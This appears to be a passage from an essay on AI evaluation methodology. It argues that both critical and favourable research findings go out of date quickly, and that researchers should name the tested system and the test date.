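The successful criticisms also went out of date. Shankar and colleagues were right about the systems of 2015, but their result does not show how well today's image models perform. Academic tests are often out of date by the time they are published. *Frontier Lag* found that the median paper in its audit tested a system that trailed the best one of the time by more than the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and that the gap was growing. More than half of the abstracts nevertheless drew conclusions about a whole class of AI systems. Researchers who find that people still do better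 should name the system and give the date of the test, just as those who claim superhuman performance should specify which humans the system surpassed.
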